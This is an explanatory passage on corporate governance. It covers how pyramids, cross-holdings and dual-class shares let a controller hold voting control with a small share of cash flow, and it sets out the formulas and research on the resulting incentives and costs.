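# Pyramids, Dual-Class Shares and the Separation of Cash-Flow Rights from Control

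## What are cash-flow rights and control rights?

The separation of cash-flow rights from control means that one person or family decides what a company does while other people are entitled to most of its profits. It arises mainly through pyramids (a controller owns part of one company, which owns part of another), cross-holdings (companies in one group own shares in each other) and dual-class shares (some shares carry more votes than others). Well-known examples are the Wallenberg group in Sweden, Samsung in Korea and Li Ka-shing's companies in Hong Kong. The subject is part of corporate governance, the study of how investors in a company can trust the people who run it.

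### A share as two rights

An ordinary share carries cash-flow rights and a vote. Cash-flow rights entitle the shareholder to a proportionate part of any dividend, and of the price if somebody buys the whole company. Shareholders vote at the shareholders' meeting, most importantly to elect the directors, who appoint the managers and approve large decisions. Control rights are the power to decide what the company does, and they usually come from having enough votes to choose the board.

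Most companies keep cash-flow rights and control rights together under the rule of one share, one vote. The OECD gives the usual reason in a brief on share classes: shareholders bear the risk of whatever value is left after other claims are paid, so they should have a corresponding say. Lenders generally have no vote, but they have protections that a shareholder who is always outvoted lacks. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, point out that lenders are paid before shareholders and write covenants into their contracts that limit what the company may do.

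A company can give some shares more votes than others without giving them a larger share of the dividends. In an invented example, Northbank Ferries has 1,000 shares. Its founder, Hanna, keeps 200 and sells 800 to the public. If every share has one vote, Hanna has 20 percent of the dividends and 20 percent of the votes, and the other shareholders can overrule her. If the company's charter instead gives each of her shares five votes, she casts 1,000 votes out of 1,800, or nearly 56 percent. She still receives only $20,000 of a $100,000 dividend, but she can now pick the whole board, even if the public shareholders, who own four-fifths of the company, all vote against her.

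The public shareholders of Northbank are outside investors, meaning shareholders who have cash-flow rights but no control. Economists write the controller's share of the cash-flow rights as alpha (α), which is 0.2 here. The wedge is the difference between her share of the votes and her share of the cash flow. At Northbank it is about 36 percentage points, and the ratio of the two shares is 2.8 to 1.

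### What a controller can gain and what others can lose

Private benefits of control are gains that go to the controller alone, such as Hanna's standing in the harbour town as the person who runs the ferries. Some private benefits harm nobody, and many do not appear in the accounts, so economists have had to measure them indirectly. If control brings privileges, a buyer should pay extra for it. Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, compared the price per share that buyers paid for controlling blocks with the market price of the remaining shares. Across 412 such deals in 39 countries, control was worth on average 14 percent of the value of a company's equity.

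An agency cost is value lost because the person making a decision does not bear its full consequences. Suppose Hanna keeps a favourite route open although it loses $50,000 a year. Her share of the loss is $10,000, which she may accept for the pleasure of keeping the route. As sole owner, she would bear the full $50,000 and might well close it. Jensen and Meckling (1976) based their theory of the firm on this comparison. They argued that a manager with outside shareholders will choose activities that leave the company worth less than it would be under a sole owner.

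Tunneling is the movement of value out of a company to its controller. If Hanna owns the pier and has Northbank rent it from her at $30,000 a year above the market rate, she gains $30,000 as landlord and loses $6,000 as shareholder. The outside investors lose the other $24,000. The overpriced rent only transfers money, whereas the favourite route wastes it, so the damage a structure does to its investors can differ from the damage it does to the economy.

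*Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) traces its title to the Czech Republic, where people used the word for the stripping of companies at the expense of their small shareholders, as if through an underground passage. Its definition excludes incompetence, jobs for relatives and foolish investments, and covers two forms of tunnelling. A controller can deal with the company on unfair terms, as Hanna does with the pier, or can enlarge her stake at the other shareholders' expense without moving any assets, for instance by having the company issue new shares to her at a low price.

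Much of this is legal. In a French case that Johnson and colleagues describe, the Peronnet family controlled a company that needed a warehouse. The family set up a second company, which it owned outright. The second company borrowed money to build the warehouse and leased it to the first, whose rent repaid the loan. A minority shareholder sued, arguing that the family had taken an opportunity that belonged to all the owners. The court sided with the family because the deal had a legitimate business purpose and the first company's sales had grown. It did not ask whether the rent was fair. Johnson and colleagues think British and American courts would have been much more suspicious.

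### Three patterns of ownership

Bebchuk and colleagues compare what restrains a controller from doing these things under three patterns of ownership.

Under dispersed ownership, thousands of people hold small stakes and professional managers run the company. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made this the standard picture of the large corporation in their 1932 book on American business. Ma (2025) lists self-dealing, low effort, perquisites, and growth for its own sake as familiar results of managers owning little of the company. Few small shareholders find it worthwhile to monitor the managers. Managers can still lose their jobs through a proxy contest, in which a dissident asks shareholders to elect a rival slate of directors, or a hostile takeover, in which a bidder buys the shares despite the managers' opposition.

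A shareholder with most of the shares, or a very large block of them, is safe from both threats but bears most of the losses from her own mistakes. With 60 percent of Northbank's ordinary shares, Hanna would bear $30,000 of the yearly loss on her favourite route. This check is limited, particularly against tunneling, because an owner of 51 percent still gains 49 cents on every dollar it moves from the subsidiary to itself. The Italian machinery maker Marcilli, another company in Johnson and colleagues, had a Swiss parent with 51 percent of its shares. Two minority shareholders complained that the parent barred Marcilli from exporting directly, resold its machines at too high a markup and overcharged it for services. The court declined to appoint an investigator.

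Bebchuk and colleagues named the third pattern the controlling-minority structure. The controller has secure command of the votes but only a minority of the cash-flow rights, like Hanna with her five-vote shares. Nobody can vote her out or buy control without her consent, so she escapes the check that managers face under dispersed ownership. Her own stake is small, so it restrains her much less than a majority owner's stake would, and the restraint weakens as α falls. Bebchuk and colleagues use the term only for secure control. A person with 20 percent of the votes in an ordinary company may run it for years because the other shareholders are scattered and passive, but is still restrained by the possibility that a bidder will collect a larger block.

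Bebchuk and colleagues name two limits on a controlling minority that do not depend on votes or stakes. One is reputation. A family that plans to sell more shares later will get a poor price if investors remember being cheated. There is some evidence that reputation matters. South African controllers with better reputations tended to hold smaller stakes, which suggests that investors trusted them with a wider gap between cash-flow rights and control. The Russian firm Menatep had already been accused of stripping profits from subsidiaries of the oil company Yukos when it acquired a second oil company, and the shares of one of the second company's subsidiaries fell sharply. Some controllers do not need to sell shares again, and reputation matters less to them.

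Courts and statutes can also limit private benefits by blocking unfair deals. Yet controlling-minority structures are more common in countries with lax company law, where outside investors should be most reluctant to buy into them. Bebchuk and colleagues called this a puzzle and did not resolve it.

### How common are these structures?

*Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1999) was the first worldwide survey of who ultimately controls large companies. It covered the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 mostly rich economies, 540 in all, with data mainly from 1995 and 1996. Where another company held the shares, the survey traced that company's owners, and so on up to the top of the chain. It counted a company as having a controlling owner if each link in the chain carried more than 20 percent of the votes, and as widely held if no such chain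 existed.

Only 36 percent of the companies were widely held. Families controlled 30 percent and states 18 percent. All 20 British companies and 16 of the 20 American ones fitted Berle and Means's description of dispersed ownership, but hardly any did in Argentina, Greece or Israel. Lowering the threshold for control to 10 percent of the votes reduced the widely held group to 24 percent.

A controlling owner may hold most of a company's capital, so La Porta and colleagues also examined the devices that separate voting rights from cash-flow rights. Among companies with a controlling owner, 26 percent were in a pyramid, with at least one other listed company between them and that owner. Unequal voting rights mattered less in most countries. On average, an owner needed 18.6 percent of a company's capital to acquire 20 percent of its votes. Controlling owners usually had no other large shareholder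 to monitor them, since in 75 percent of cases nobody else held even 10 percent of the votes.

The main test probably undercounts companies with a controlling shareholder. Peter Munk, the founder, chairman and chief executive of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, held 79.7 percent of the votes in a holding company, Horsham, with 7.3 percent of its capital. Horsham in turn owned 16.3 percent of Barrick. Munk plainly ran Barrick with a claim to only a very small share of its profits, but the table lists Barrick as widely held because Horsham's stake was below the test's 20 percent threshold.

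The OECD's *Global public markets and corporate ownership* has more recent figures, which cover far more companies but measure something slightly different. It draws on 46,086 listed companies in 98 markets at the end of 2024. In 44 percent of them, the three largest shareholders together own more than half of the equity. The figure is 17 percent in the United States, 53 percent in Europe and 71 percent in Latin America. Listed companies in much of the world thus still normally have large owners, though the OECD counts investment funds as well as families, parent companies and states.

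These are shares of equity, however, and a controlling minority holder by definition does not own much equity. The measure can therefore be misleading about control. In Sweden, the three largest holders own more than half of the equity in just 27 percent of listed companies, so ownership looks almost as dispersed as in Canada. Yet 59 percent of the Swedish companies in a 2007 survey for the European Commission had shares with multiple votes. *One Share, One Vote* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) reports that the survey covered 464 companies in 16 European countries and found at least one device for enhancing control in 44 percent of them, with pyramids in 27 percent and dual-class shares in 24 percent. In the United States, about 6 percent of listed companies had more than one class of common stock between 1995 and 2002.

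Such figures vary a lot with the sample. The same European survey found pyramids in 3 percent of its British companies, while a study of more than four thousand European companies, many of them small, reported 22 percent for Britain.

The OECD's *Corporate ownership and concentration* (2022) gives a later estimate for pyramids. It examined the largest listed companies, usually 50 per country, in 14 countries at the end of 2019. About a third were subsidiaries in a larger group, and 31 percent of those subsidiaries, or roughly one in ten of all the companies examined, had another listed company as their ultimate parent. In Chile, nearly one in three of the companies examined did. The count includes only holdings above 25 percent of the equity, so it misses groups that families hold together with smaller stakes. Sixty percent of the jurisdictions that the OECD tracks now permit shares with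 different numbers of votes, up from 44 percent in 2020.

Controlling minorities are therefore common in stock markets, even if nobody can give their exact number. Whether they harm other shareholders is an open question, and harder to settle than the story of Hanna and her pier suggests. Investors who can read Northbank's charter may refuse to pay full price for its shares. If the discount is large enough, they earn an ordinary return, and Hanna has paid in advance for whatever she later takes. A controller who does not fear losing control may also do things for a company that a less secure one would not. And as Adams and Ferreira stress, companies choose their own ownership structures, so a low share price at a company like Northbank could reflect the kind of company that chooses such a structure rather than the effect of how votes are allocated.

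## How can a small stake control a whole company?

Hanna controls Northbank with 20 percent of its shares, but she could do so with fewer. Each of her shares carries five votes, so 167 of the 1,000 shares would be enough, giving her 835 votes against the public shareholders' 833. Similar arithmetic gives the smallest stake that secures control under each of the three devices. The calculations below define control as half the votes, ignoring the one extra vote that breaks a tie.

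### Shares with extra votes

Suppose each insider share has k votes and each public share has one, and let x be the insider's fraction of all the shares. She has kx votes against 1 − x for the public. The two sides are level when kx = 1 − x, which gives

x = 1/(k + 1).

If each insider share carries ten votes, an insider needs just over 1/11 of the equity, or about 9.1 percent, to hold a majority of the votes. *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) illustrates this with a company of 1,000 shares, in which an insider with 91 ten-vote shares casts 910 votes and everybody else casts 909. Lyft and Pinterest went public with twenty votes per insider share, which lowers the minimum to 4.8 percent. The founder of the games company Zynga had seventy votes per share, enough to outvote the ordinary one-vote shares with 1.4 percent of the equity.

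If the public shares have no votes, there is no lower limit on the stake needed to control a company. Snap sold only non-voting shares when it went public in 2017, and its two founders held 89 percent of the votes and about 36 percent of the equity after the sale. A company can also issue new non-voting shares to all its shareholders as a dividend, in proportion to their holdings. The founders can then sell the new shares and keep the old ones, which carry the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that Snap's founders could in this way reduce their combined stake to about 2.8 percent and still have a majority of the votes.

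Some charters guarantee certain shareholders a fixed percentage of the votes or board seats, rather than a fixed number of votes per share. Ford's charter gives the Ford family 40 percent of the votes regardless of its stake, which fell from 12 percent in 1956 to 1.78 percent in early 2015. The family that controls the New York Times Company elects 70 percent of the directors with less than 11 percent of the equity.

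The gap can also widen over time without any change to the charter. In most American dual-class companies, a ten-vote share turns into a one-vote share when its owner sells it. A founder who owns 40 of a company's 100 shares, all with ten votes, has 87 percent of the votes if the other 60 shares have one vote each. If she sells half her shares and they convert, she still has 71.4 percent, whereas she would fall to 43.5 percent and lose her majority if the sold shares kept their ten votes. Her share of the votes also rises when other early investors sell and their shares convert. At Google, the founders' share of the votes rose from 38.5 percent in 2004 to more than 54 percent in 2015, although their share of the equity fell from 28 to 12.9 percent. This happened because venture capital funds were selling their ten-vote shares faster than the founders were.

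Of the 122 controlled dual-class companies that Bebchuk and Kastiel found in a broad American share index in 2017, 43 percent used the ten-to-one ratio. Only 5 percent had a lower ratio without another device, such as a fixed share of board seats, to make up for it. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with about 12 percent of the equity, according to the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance. That stake is not far above the minimum needed for control at ten-to-one.

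### Chains of companies

A pyramid works with ordinary shares. Suppose Hanna owns half of Harbour Holdings, Harbour owns half of Coast Holdings, and Coast owns half of Northbank. She elects Harbour's board, which votes Harbour's shares in Coast to elect Coast's board. Coast's board then votes Coast's shares in Northbank, so Hanna has as much control over Northbank as she has over Harbour.

The money shrinks on its way up, because outside investors take half at every level. When Northbank pays a dividend of $100,000, Coast receives $50,000. If Coast and Harbour pass on everything they receive, Harbour gets $25,000 and Hanna $12,500. Her share of Northbank's cash flow is the product of the stakes along the chain:

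α = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Through a chain of three 50 percent stakes, Hanna has a right to 12.5 percent of Northbank's cash flow. If Northbank is worth $8 million and the holding companies own nothing else, Hanna controls it with a stake worth $1 million.

Bebchuk and colleagues prove that a pyramid can give a controller complete control of a company's assets with any fraction of the cash flow, however small. This is possible because each additional level held through a 50 percent stake halves the controller's share of the cash flow and leaves control intact. Seven levels bring that share below 1 percent, and ten bring it below 0.1 percent.

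In practice, the owner at the top of a chain often holds less than half the votes at each level, which takes less capital but makes control less secure. In the mid-1990s Li Ka-shing's family owned 35 percent of Cheung Kong, which owned 43.9 percent of Hutchison Whampoa, so the family had a claim on about 15.4 percent of Hutchison's profits.

When several chains lead to the same company, the controller's claims through them add up. La Porta and colleagues give Fiat as an example. The Agnelli family had all the votes and 49.95 percent of the capital of a holding company, Ifi, which owned 14.8 percent of Fiat's capital. That chain gave the family a claim on 7.4 percent of Fiat's capital. Ifi also controlled a second holding company, Ifil, and owned 26.5 percent of its capital. Ifil owned another 6.1 percent of Fiat's capital. This longer chain added only 0.8 percent, bringing the family's claim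 to about 8.2 percent, while the two holding companies had 31.5 percent of Fiat's votes. The gap came partly from the pyramid and partly from shares with unequal votes.

### Companies that own each other

Cross-holdings are harder to follow, because companies appear among their own indirect owners. Give Northbank a sister company of the same size, Southbank. Hanna owns a fraction s of each, each company owns a fraction h of the other, and the public owns the rest. Southbank's directors decide how to vote its Northbank shares, and Northbank's directors do the same with its Southbank shares. Once Hanna has her own people on both boards, they can keep re-electing one another. She has control if

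s + h ≥ ½.

Her claim on the cash comes in two parts. She receives s of what Northbank earns directly. A further fraction h goes to Southbank, and she is entitled to α of that, as she is of everything else Southbank has. So α = s + hα, which rearranges to

α = s/(1 − h).

If s is one eighteenth (about 5.6 percent) and h is four ninths (about 44.4 percent), then s + h is one half and α is 10 percent. Suppose each ferry company earns $100,000 from its own business and pays out everything it receives. Each also receives $80,000 from its sister company, so it pays $180,000 in dividends: $80,000 to the sister company, $10,000 to Hanna and $90,000 to the public.

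The mutually held shares count in full at the shareholders' meeting, where they make up nearly all of the half of the votes that Hanna controls. But the dividends on them only move between the two companies until they reach somebody outside the pair. All the money therefore ends up with Hanna and the public, who together hold just 55.6 percent of each company's shares. Hanna's 5.6 percent is a tenth of that, so Hanna gets a tenth of the money.

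Bebchuk and colleagues' second proposition is that cross-holdings can also make α arbitrarily low. For any target α, setting s = α/[2(1 − α)] and h = ½ − s gives exactly half the votes. To reach an α of 1 percent, Hanna would need about 0.5 percent of each company directly, with mutual holdings of 49.5 percent.

Most real groups are less symmetrical. Bebchuk and colleagues list the holdings of Charoen Pokphand, a Thai group whose main listed company, CP Feedmill, owned 57 percent of one affiliate, CP Northeastern, and 60 percent of another, Bangkok Agro-Industrial. Bangkok Agro-Industrial also owned 5 percent of Feedmill. Including smaller stakes, the group held 72 percent of the votes in Bangkok Agro-Industrial but, by the same method of calculation, a claim on only about 30 percent of its cash flow. Nearly all of this separation comes from the chain of ownership down through Feedmill, rather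 than from Bangkok Agro-Industrial's 5 percent stake in Feedmill.

The law can stop cross-holdings from adding to an owner's control by removing their votes. If the mutually held shares in the ferry companies could not vote, Hanna would have 5.6 of the remaining 55.6 percent, or a tenth of the votes, the same as her share of the cash. Under the Delaware Code (2024), a company's shares lose their votes if they belong to another company in which it holds a majority of the votes. The cross-holding in Hanna's scheme is only 44.4 percent, so it keeps its votes. California has a similar rule that applies above 25 percent, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *Why A Delaware Corporation Can Not Be A Subsidiary Of A California Corporation*, and that rule would defeat her scheme.

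Korea sets the threshold for this restriction at 10 percent, as Chambers and Partners' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025) explains. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Zinc Repeatedly Forms Cross-Shareholding Ahead of Regular General Meeting* describes how the metals company Korea Zinc used the restriction against a rival shareholder in January 2025, creating a circular shareholding to block the rival's votes at a shareholders' meeting.

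### Choosing among the devices

To bring α down to 10 percent and keep half the votes, Hanna needs only one company if her shares have nine votes each and all others have one. She needs two companies if they hold each other's shares, and four if she builds a pyramid with at least half the votes at each level. Dual-class shares are the only one of the three devices that works within a single company. They are the easiest to restrict, because a legislature or stock exchange can ban them or cap the ratio of votes between classes, though American exchanges impose no cap.

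Dual-class shares are also the easiest arrangement for an investor to see. Northbank's charter states how many votes each share has, so an investor who also has a list of Hanna's holdings can work out how many votes Hanna controls. In a pyramid, the investor has to find the owners of every company up the chain, some of which may be private or foreign. Cross-holdings conceal the most, because the controller's direct stake can look trivial. Bebchuk and colleagues report the view that this is why cross-holdings are popular in Asia. When La Porta and colleagues looked for the owners of Korea's chaebols (its large family-controlled groups), their sources contradicted one another so badly that they used data from 1984 instead.

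Tax Justice Network's *More beneficial ownership loopholes to plug* (2019) describes an extreme case in which a woman named Mary owns 2 percent of company A. Company B owns the rest of A, company C owns B, and A owns C. No other person has a share in any of them, so Mary controls all three, yet a disclosure rule with a 25 percent ownership threshold would miss her. With s at 2 percent and h at 98 percent, the formula gives her an α of 100 percent, because no other person can receive the cash. A loop of companies can therefore hide a controller without separating her votes from her cash-flow rights.

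A company can, in principle, undo a dual-class structure simply by amending its charter so that every share has one vote. Nobody has to sell any shares, but a controller with most of the votes can usually block the change. Adams and Ferreira cite figures showing that the proportion of listed companies with two share classes fell in every European country in one sample.

Dismantling a pyramid involves selling a stake or merging two levels, and the outside investors at each level have to get a fair price. This has happened in Italy, where the proportion of companies under pyramid control fell from 56.5 percent in 1993 to 45.8 percent in 2005. Cross-holdings can be sold off gradually, but the controller loses a vote with every share that goes to an outsider. Indonesia's Riady family promised to reduce the cross-holdings in its Lippo group over time, which helped it win acceptance for a 1996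 restructuring in which it also sold most of its own shares in Lippo Bank. It kept control of the bank through a chain of affiliates, so the separation of ownership from control probably increased.

Few controllers hold the smallest stake that would keep them in control. In an American sample from 1985 that Bebchuk and colleagues cite, insiders at dual-class companies had a median of 56.9 percent of the votes and 24 percent of the cash-flow rights. With a ten-to-one voting ratio between the share classes, they could have kept a majority of the votes with less than half of those cash-flow rights.

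### Measuring control through a chain

Multiplying the stakes along a pyramid gives α, but this method does not work for control. Hanna's three stakes of 50 percent multiply to 12.5 percent, yet she picks Northbank's whole board. Most researchers instead use the weakest-link rule, which sets a controller's voting rights equal to the smallest stake in the chain. If she holds 40 percent of the votes in one company, which holds 20 percent of the votes in another, her voting rights in the second are 20 percent under this rule. Her cash-flow rights there are 8 percent, so the wedge is 12 percentage points.

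The 20 percent test for a controlling owner adds a threshold to this rule. Peter Munk's Barrick Gold counts as family-controlled under the other common threshold, 10 percent.

The choice of rule can matter even more than the threshold. Some studies count only the votes in the last link, provided that the owner controls the company above it. Adams and Ferreira give the example of a family that owns 25 percent of a company, which owns all of a second company. The family has 25 percent of the votes in the second company under the weakest-link rule and 100 percent under the last-link rule. Its cash-flow rights are 25 percent either way, so a study would record no wedge under the first rule and a wedge of 75 percentage points under the second.

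Edwards and Weichenrieder (2004), in *How Weak Is the Weakest-Link Principle?*, object that the weakest-link rule has no theory behind it. If a holding company owns 25 percent of the company below it, the rule gives the holding company's owner 25 percent of the control, whether that owner has 26 percent of the holding company or 90 percent. The rule also ignores how the other shares are distributed, although a 21 percent block gives more control when everyone else holds a few shares than when three rivals hold 9 percent each.

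Edwards and Weichenrieder instead measure voting power, meaning how often a shareholder's votes would decide the result. Suppose three shareholders have 45, 35 and 20 percent. Any two of them can outvote the third, so all three have equal power despite their unequal stakes. The Shapley-Shubik index measures this power by counting how often each shareholder turns a coalition into a majority, across every order in which the shareholders could join. In a chain of companies, Edwards and Weichenrieder multiply the index values across levels.

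These choices can change which shareholder appears to control a company, as they do for the German printing-equipment company Linotype-Hell. In 1991 Siemens held a third of its votes, and the Siemens family held 10 percent of the votes in Siemens. Another company, Frega, held 16.7 percent of the votes in Linotype-Hell, and Commerzbank had 40 percent of Frega. Following the largest direct shareholder upwards, as La Porta and colleagues do, makes the Siemens family the ultimate owner with 10 percent. Applying the weakest-link rule to the other chain gives Commerzbank 16.7 percent. The Shapley-Shubik index gives them similar power, 4.9 percent for the family and 5.6 percent for the bank. Banzhaf's index gives the family all the power and the bank none, a result that Edwards and Weichenrieder themselves find implausible.

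Across 97 large listed German companies, they found that the largest owner had on average 47.8 percent of the control rights by the weakest-link rule, 64.1 percent by the Shapley-Shubik index and 80.7 percent by Banzhaf's. The largest direct shareholder had 47.2 percent of the votes on average, so tracing ownership up through the chains made little difference. *Control Rights, Pyramids, and the Measurement of Ownership Concentration* (2009) later compared the measures and found that the weakest-link rule did poorly at identifying how ownership affects share values in Germany, and that measures that traced the chains did no better than the votes of immediate shareholders. That may not hold in countries with longer chains or more loops, where the immediate shareholder is often another company in the group.

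## What does the gap do to a controller's incentives?

The controller's share of cash-flow rights, α, determines how much of a loss the controller bears, however researchers measure control. Bebchuk and colleagues used this to calculate how bad a decision a controller would be willing to make when choosing a project, deciding whether to keep an asset, or selling control.

### Choosing the worse project

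Suppose Northbank has enough money for either a new terminal or a ship bearing Hanna's family name, but not both. The terminal is worth $500,000 to the shareholders and gives Hanna nothing extra. The ship is worth $380,000 to the shareholders, and Hanna values the honour at $30,000. Even counting the honour, the ship is worth $90,000 less than the terminal. With 20 percent of the shares, Hanna gets $100,000 from the terminal, and $76,000 plus the honour, or $106,000, from the ship, so she orders the ship. If she owned half the company, she would get $250,000 from the terminal and $220,000 from the ship, including the honour, so she would build the terminal.

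In general, let V be the total value of a project and B the part that the controller enjoys privately. The shareholders divide V − B, so the controller receives α(V − B) + B. She picks X if

α[V(X) − B(X)] + B(X) > α[V(Y) − B(Y)] + B(Y).

Collecting the private benefits on one side and dividing by α gives

V(Y) − V(X) < [(1 − α)/α] × [B(X) − B(Y)].

The left side is the value lost by choosing the worse project. The right side is the largest loss the controller will tolerate, which is the extra private benefit multiplied by a factor that depends only on α. For Hanna the factor is 4, so she would give up to $120,000 of value for an extra private benefit of $30,000.

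| Controller's share of cash flow (α) | Factor (1 − α)/α | Loss tolerated for a private benefit worth 3% of project X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 27% |
| 0.02 | 49 | 147% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 297% |

A controller with half the cash flow rejects the better project only if it is less than 3 percent more valuable than the alternative. With a tenth of the cash flow, she rejects it if it is less than 27 percent more valuable.

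The factor rises faster than α falls because the controller bears less of the loss and also takes more of her private benefit from other people. Cutting α from 0.5 to 0.1, a fivefold reduction, multiplies the factor by nine. Each further one-point cut also raises the factor by more than the last. Going from 50 to 49 percent adds about 0.04, while going from 2 to 1 percent adds 50.

The expected cost grows faster still, because a controller with a smaller stake makes more bad choices and the additional ones are worse. Suppose the better project's advantage is equally likely to be any amount up to some high ceiling. A controller who tolerates losses nine times as large then makes nine times as many bad choices, and the average loss is nine times as large, so the expected cost is 81 times as high.

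*The Perils of Small Minority Controllers* uses a simpler version that counts the company's loss but not the controller's gain. The controller accepts any loss smaller than B/α. For a private benefit of $100 million, a controller with 25 percent of the equity would let the company lose up to $400 million, and one with 5 percent would let it lose up to $2 billion. Subtracting the controller's $100 million gain leaves net losses of $300 million and $1.9 billion, which equal B times (1 − α)/α.

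The formula measures waste, not simple transfers such as the overpriced rent on Hanna's pier. That rent leaves V unchanged, and Hanna profits from it whenever α is below 1.

### Keeping the company too large

The same reasoning applies to the size of a company. Suppose Northbank owns a shipyard with a total value of V, including a private benefit B to Hanna, and somebody offers to buy it for P. If she sells and pays out the proceeds, she receives αP. If she keeps it, she has α(V − B) + B. She refuses to sell whenever

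P − V < [(1 − α)/α] × B.

If a controller takes 5 percent of the shipyard's value as a private benefit and has half the cash flow, she will sell the shipyard for any price more than 5 percent above its value. If she has a tenth of the cash flow, the price must be more than 45 percent above its value. The same calculation applies to buying a shipyard, so at a tenth of the cash flow she would have the company overpay by up to 45 percent.

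Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect controlling-minority companies to retain cash, expand, and become conglomerates more readily than other companies do. *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers* applies the argument to other choices, including whether the controller should remain chief executive and which of her companies should get a promising opportunity or a talented manager.

### Selling control

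A sale of control can replace a poor controller with a better one, but private benefits can outweigh the company's value in the decision to sell. The outcome depends on whether the law lets a controller keep the premium a buyer pays for her shares. The market rule, which the United States follows, lets her keep it, while the equal-opportunity rule requires the buyer to offer the other shareholders the same terms.

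Suppose Northbank's shares are worth $7.6 million in total when Hanna controls the company, and she receives private benefits worth $400,000. A more capable buyer would raise the value of the shares to $9 million and receive private benefits of only $100,000, so the combined value would rise from $8 million to $9.1 million. But Hanna's 20 percent block, including the private benefits, is worth $1.92 million to her and only $1.9 million to the buyer, so no sale takes place under the market rule.

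A greedier buyer would reduce the value of the shares to $7 million and take $600,000 in private benefits. The block would be worth $2 million to this buyer, who could therefore offer more than it is worth to Hanna, even though the company's total value would fall by $400,000. The outside investors would lose $480,000.

The market rule allows a sale if private benefits plus α times the value of the firm's shares would be higher under the new controller than under the old one. If the new controller would have smaller private benefits, a sale goes through only when total value rises by more than (1 − α)/α times the difference in private benefits. If the new controller would have larger ones, a sale can go through even when total value falls by up to that amount.

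The equal-opportunity rule would stop the greedy buyer, who can pay at most $7.6 million for the whole company. Hanna's fifth of that is $1.52 million, less than she has already. But the rule also makes an efficient sale harder. The capable buyer can pay at most $9.1 million, which would give Hanna $1.82 million. She will sell only if

V(new) − V(old) > [(1 − α)/α] × B(old),

which for Northbank means an improvement of more than $1.6 million, compared with $1.2 million under the market rule. If her private benefits exceeded a quarter of the company's total value, she would refuse even a buyer who could double it.

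Bebchuk's *Efficient and Inefficient Sales of Corporate Control* found the same trade-off in a general comparison of the rules. The market rule is better at allowing sales that raise value, and the equal-opportunity rule is better at preventing sales that reduce it. A small α worsens both kinds of mistake, blocking good sales and allowing bad ones.

### Is heavy borrowing any different?

An owner can also run a company on other people's money by borrowing. Bebchuk and colleagues compare two Canadian families. The Reichmanns financed their property company, Olympia and York, largely with debt, while the Bronfmans relied more on outside shareholders to build a group of interlocking companies.

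Suppose a controller owns all the shares of a company that owes most of its cash flow to lenders. If there is no chance of insolvency, the lenders receive a fixed amount and she bears the whole cost of a bad project. If the company becomes insolvent with probability p, the lenders bear the cost in that event. Assuming that the choice of project does not affect p and that she takes her private benefits before any insolvency, she picks the worse project whenever

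V(Y) − V(X) < [p/(1 − p)] × [B(X) − B(Y)].

The probability of staying solvent takes the place of α. A 10 percent chance of insolvency gives a factor of only 0.11. To match the factor of 9 that comes with holding a tenth of the cash-flow rights, the company would need a 90 percent chance of insolvency, a risk few lenders would knowingly accept.

Both assumptions are simplifications. A heavily indebted owner may prefer risky projects because she keeps the gains and lenders share the losses. This strengthens her incentive to choose an inefficient project if it is also the riskier one. But she can lose the company and its private benefits in an insolvency, which makes her more careful.

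Debt also changes the incentive to pay out cash. Hanna gets a fifth of any dividend but all the private benefits of whatever Northbank keeps. An owner with all the shares gets the whole dividend and might lose to creditors whatever she leaves in the company, so she may pay out too much and leave the company too small.

Lenders' covenants limit such behaviour. A borrower who breaks them may have to repay the loan at once and can lose control of the company, whereas Hanna's shareholders can make no comparable threat. Bebchuk and colleagues suggest that a controlling minority shareholder might even borrow to reassure other shareholders, because interest payments leave her less cash to spend and a competent bank would watch what she does with the rest. But a bank protects its own loan, and it may have ties to the controller. People regarded Sweden's largest commercial bank as the Wallenbergs'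 bank, although the family owned only 8 percent of it.

### What the formulas leave out

The factor multiplies private benefits, so a controller who can take no such benefits has no reason to choose the worse project, even if she owns only 1 percent of the company. The formulas also assume that no court, creditor or concern for reputation stops her. They therefore show how strong the temptation is, not how much value controllers actually destroy.

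Dennis Sheehan, in a published comment on Bebchuk and colleagues, suspected that the real costs were small. He had found that majority shareholders in American companies often held 60, 70 or 80 percent of the stock when just over half would have been enough, and he saw little systematic evidence that they exploited the minority. But this is weak evidence about controlling minorities, because the factor for an owner with 60 percent is only 0.67, and the theory does not predict much waste at that level.

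Sheehan's other, more relevant example is Thermo Electron, an American company that had spun off about 25 companies while generally keeping enough shares to control them. Its own stock sold for less than the value of those holdings, which suggested to him that the parent was subsidising the outside investors rather than taking from them. But this is a single case, and a holding company can trade at a discount for other reasons.

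A small stake may also have a benefit. An owner with most of her wealth in one company may avoid risks that diversified shareholders would like it to take, and *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers* concedes that a smaller stake could make her bolder. De La Bruslerie (2026), in *Dual class shares design in corporate firms*, goes further and models the wedge as part of an implicit contract that both the controller and the investors accept. In his simulations, the two sides find it harder to agree under one share, one vote. Ratios of ten or twenty votes per share are justified only for companies that depend heavily on specialised assets or have unusually good prospects.

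Legal limits on controllers can change quickly. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (2025) explains that, for years, a controller's deal with a Delaware company could avoid the courts' strictest fairness review only with two separate approvals. Delaware's SB 21 relaxed that protection in 2025, and the state's supreme court upheld the law, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality Of DGCL Amendments Adopted As SB 21* (2026).

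*Controllers Unbound* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) predicts that the change will increase private benefits and that public investors will lose more than controllers gain. The prediction fits the formula. When the law allows larger private benefits, a controller with a small stake will accept a loss in company value that is a multiple of the increase in those benefits.

### Can separation help a better manager take over?

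In the examples of selling control, everybody knows what Northbank would be worth under each owner. In practice, people know more about their own abilities than about other people's. In two theories based on this unequal knowledge, separating votes from cash flow can make it easier to replace a controller.

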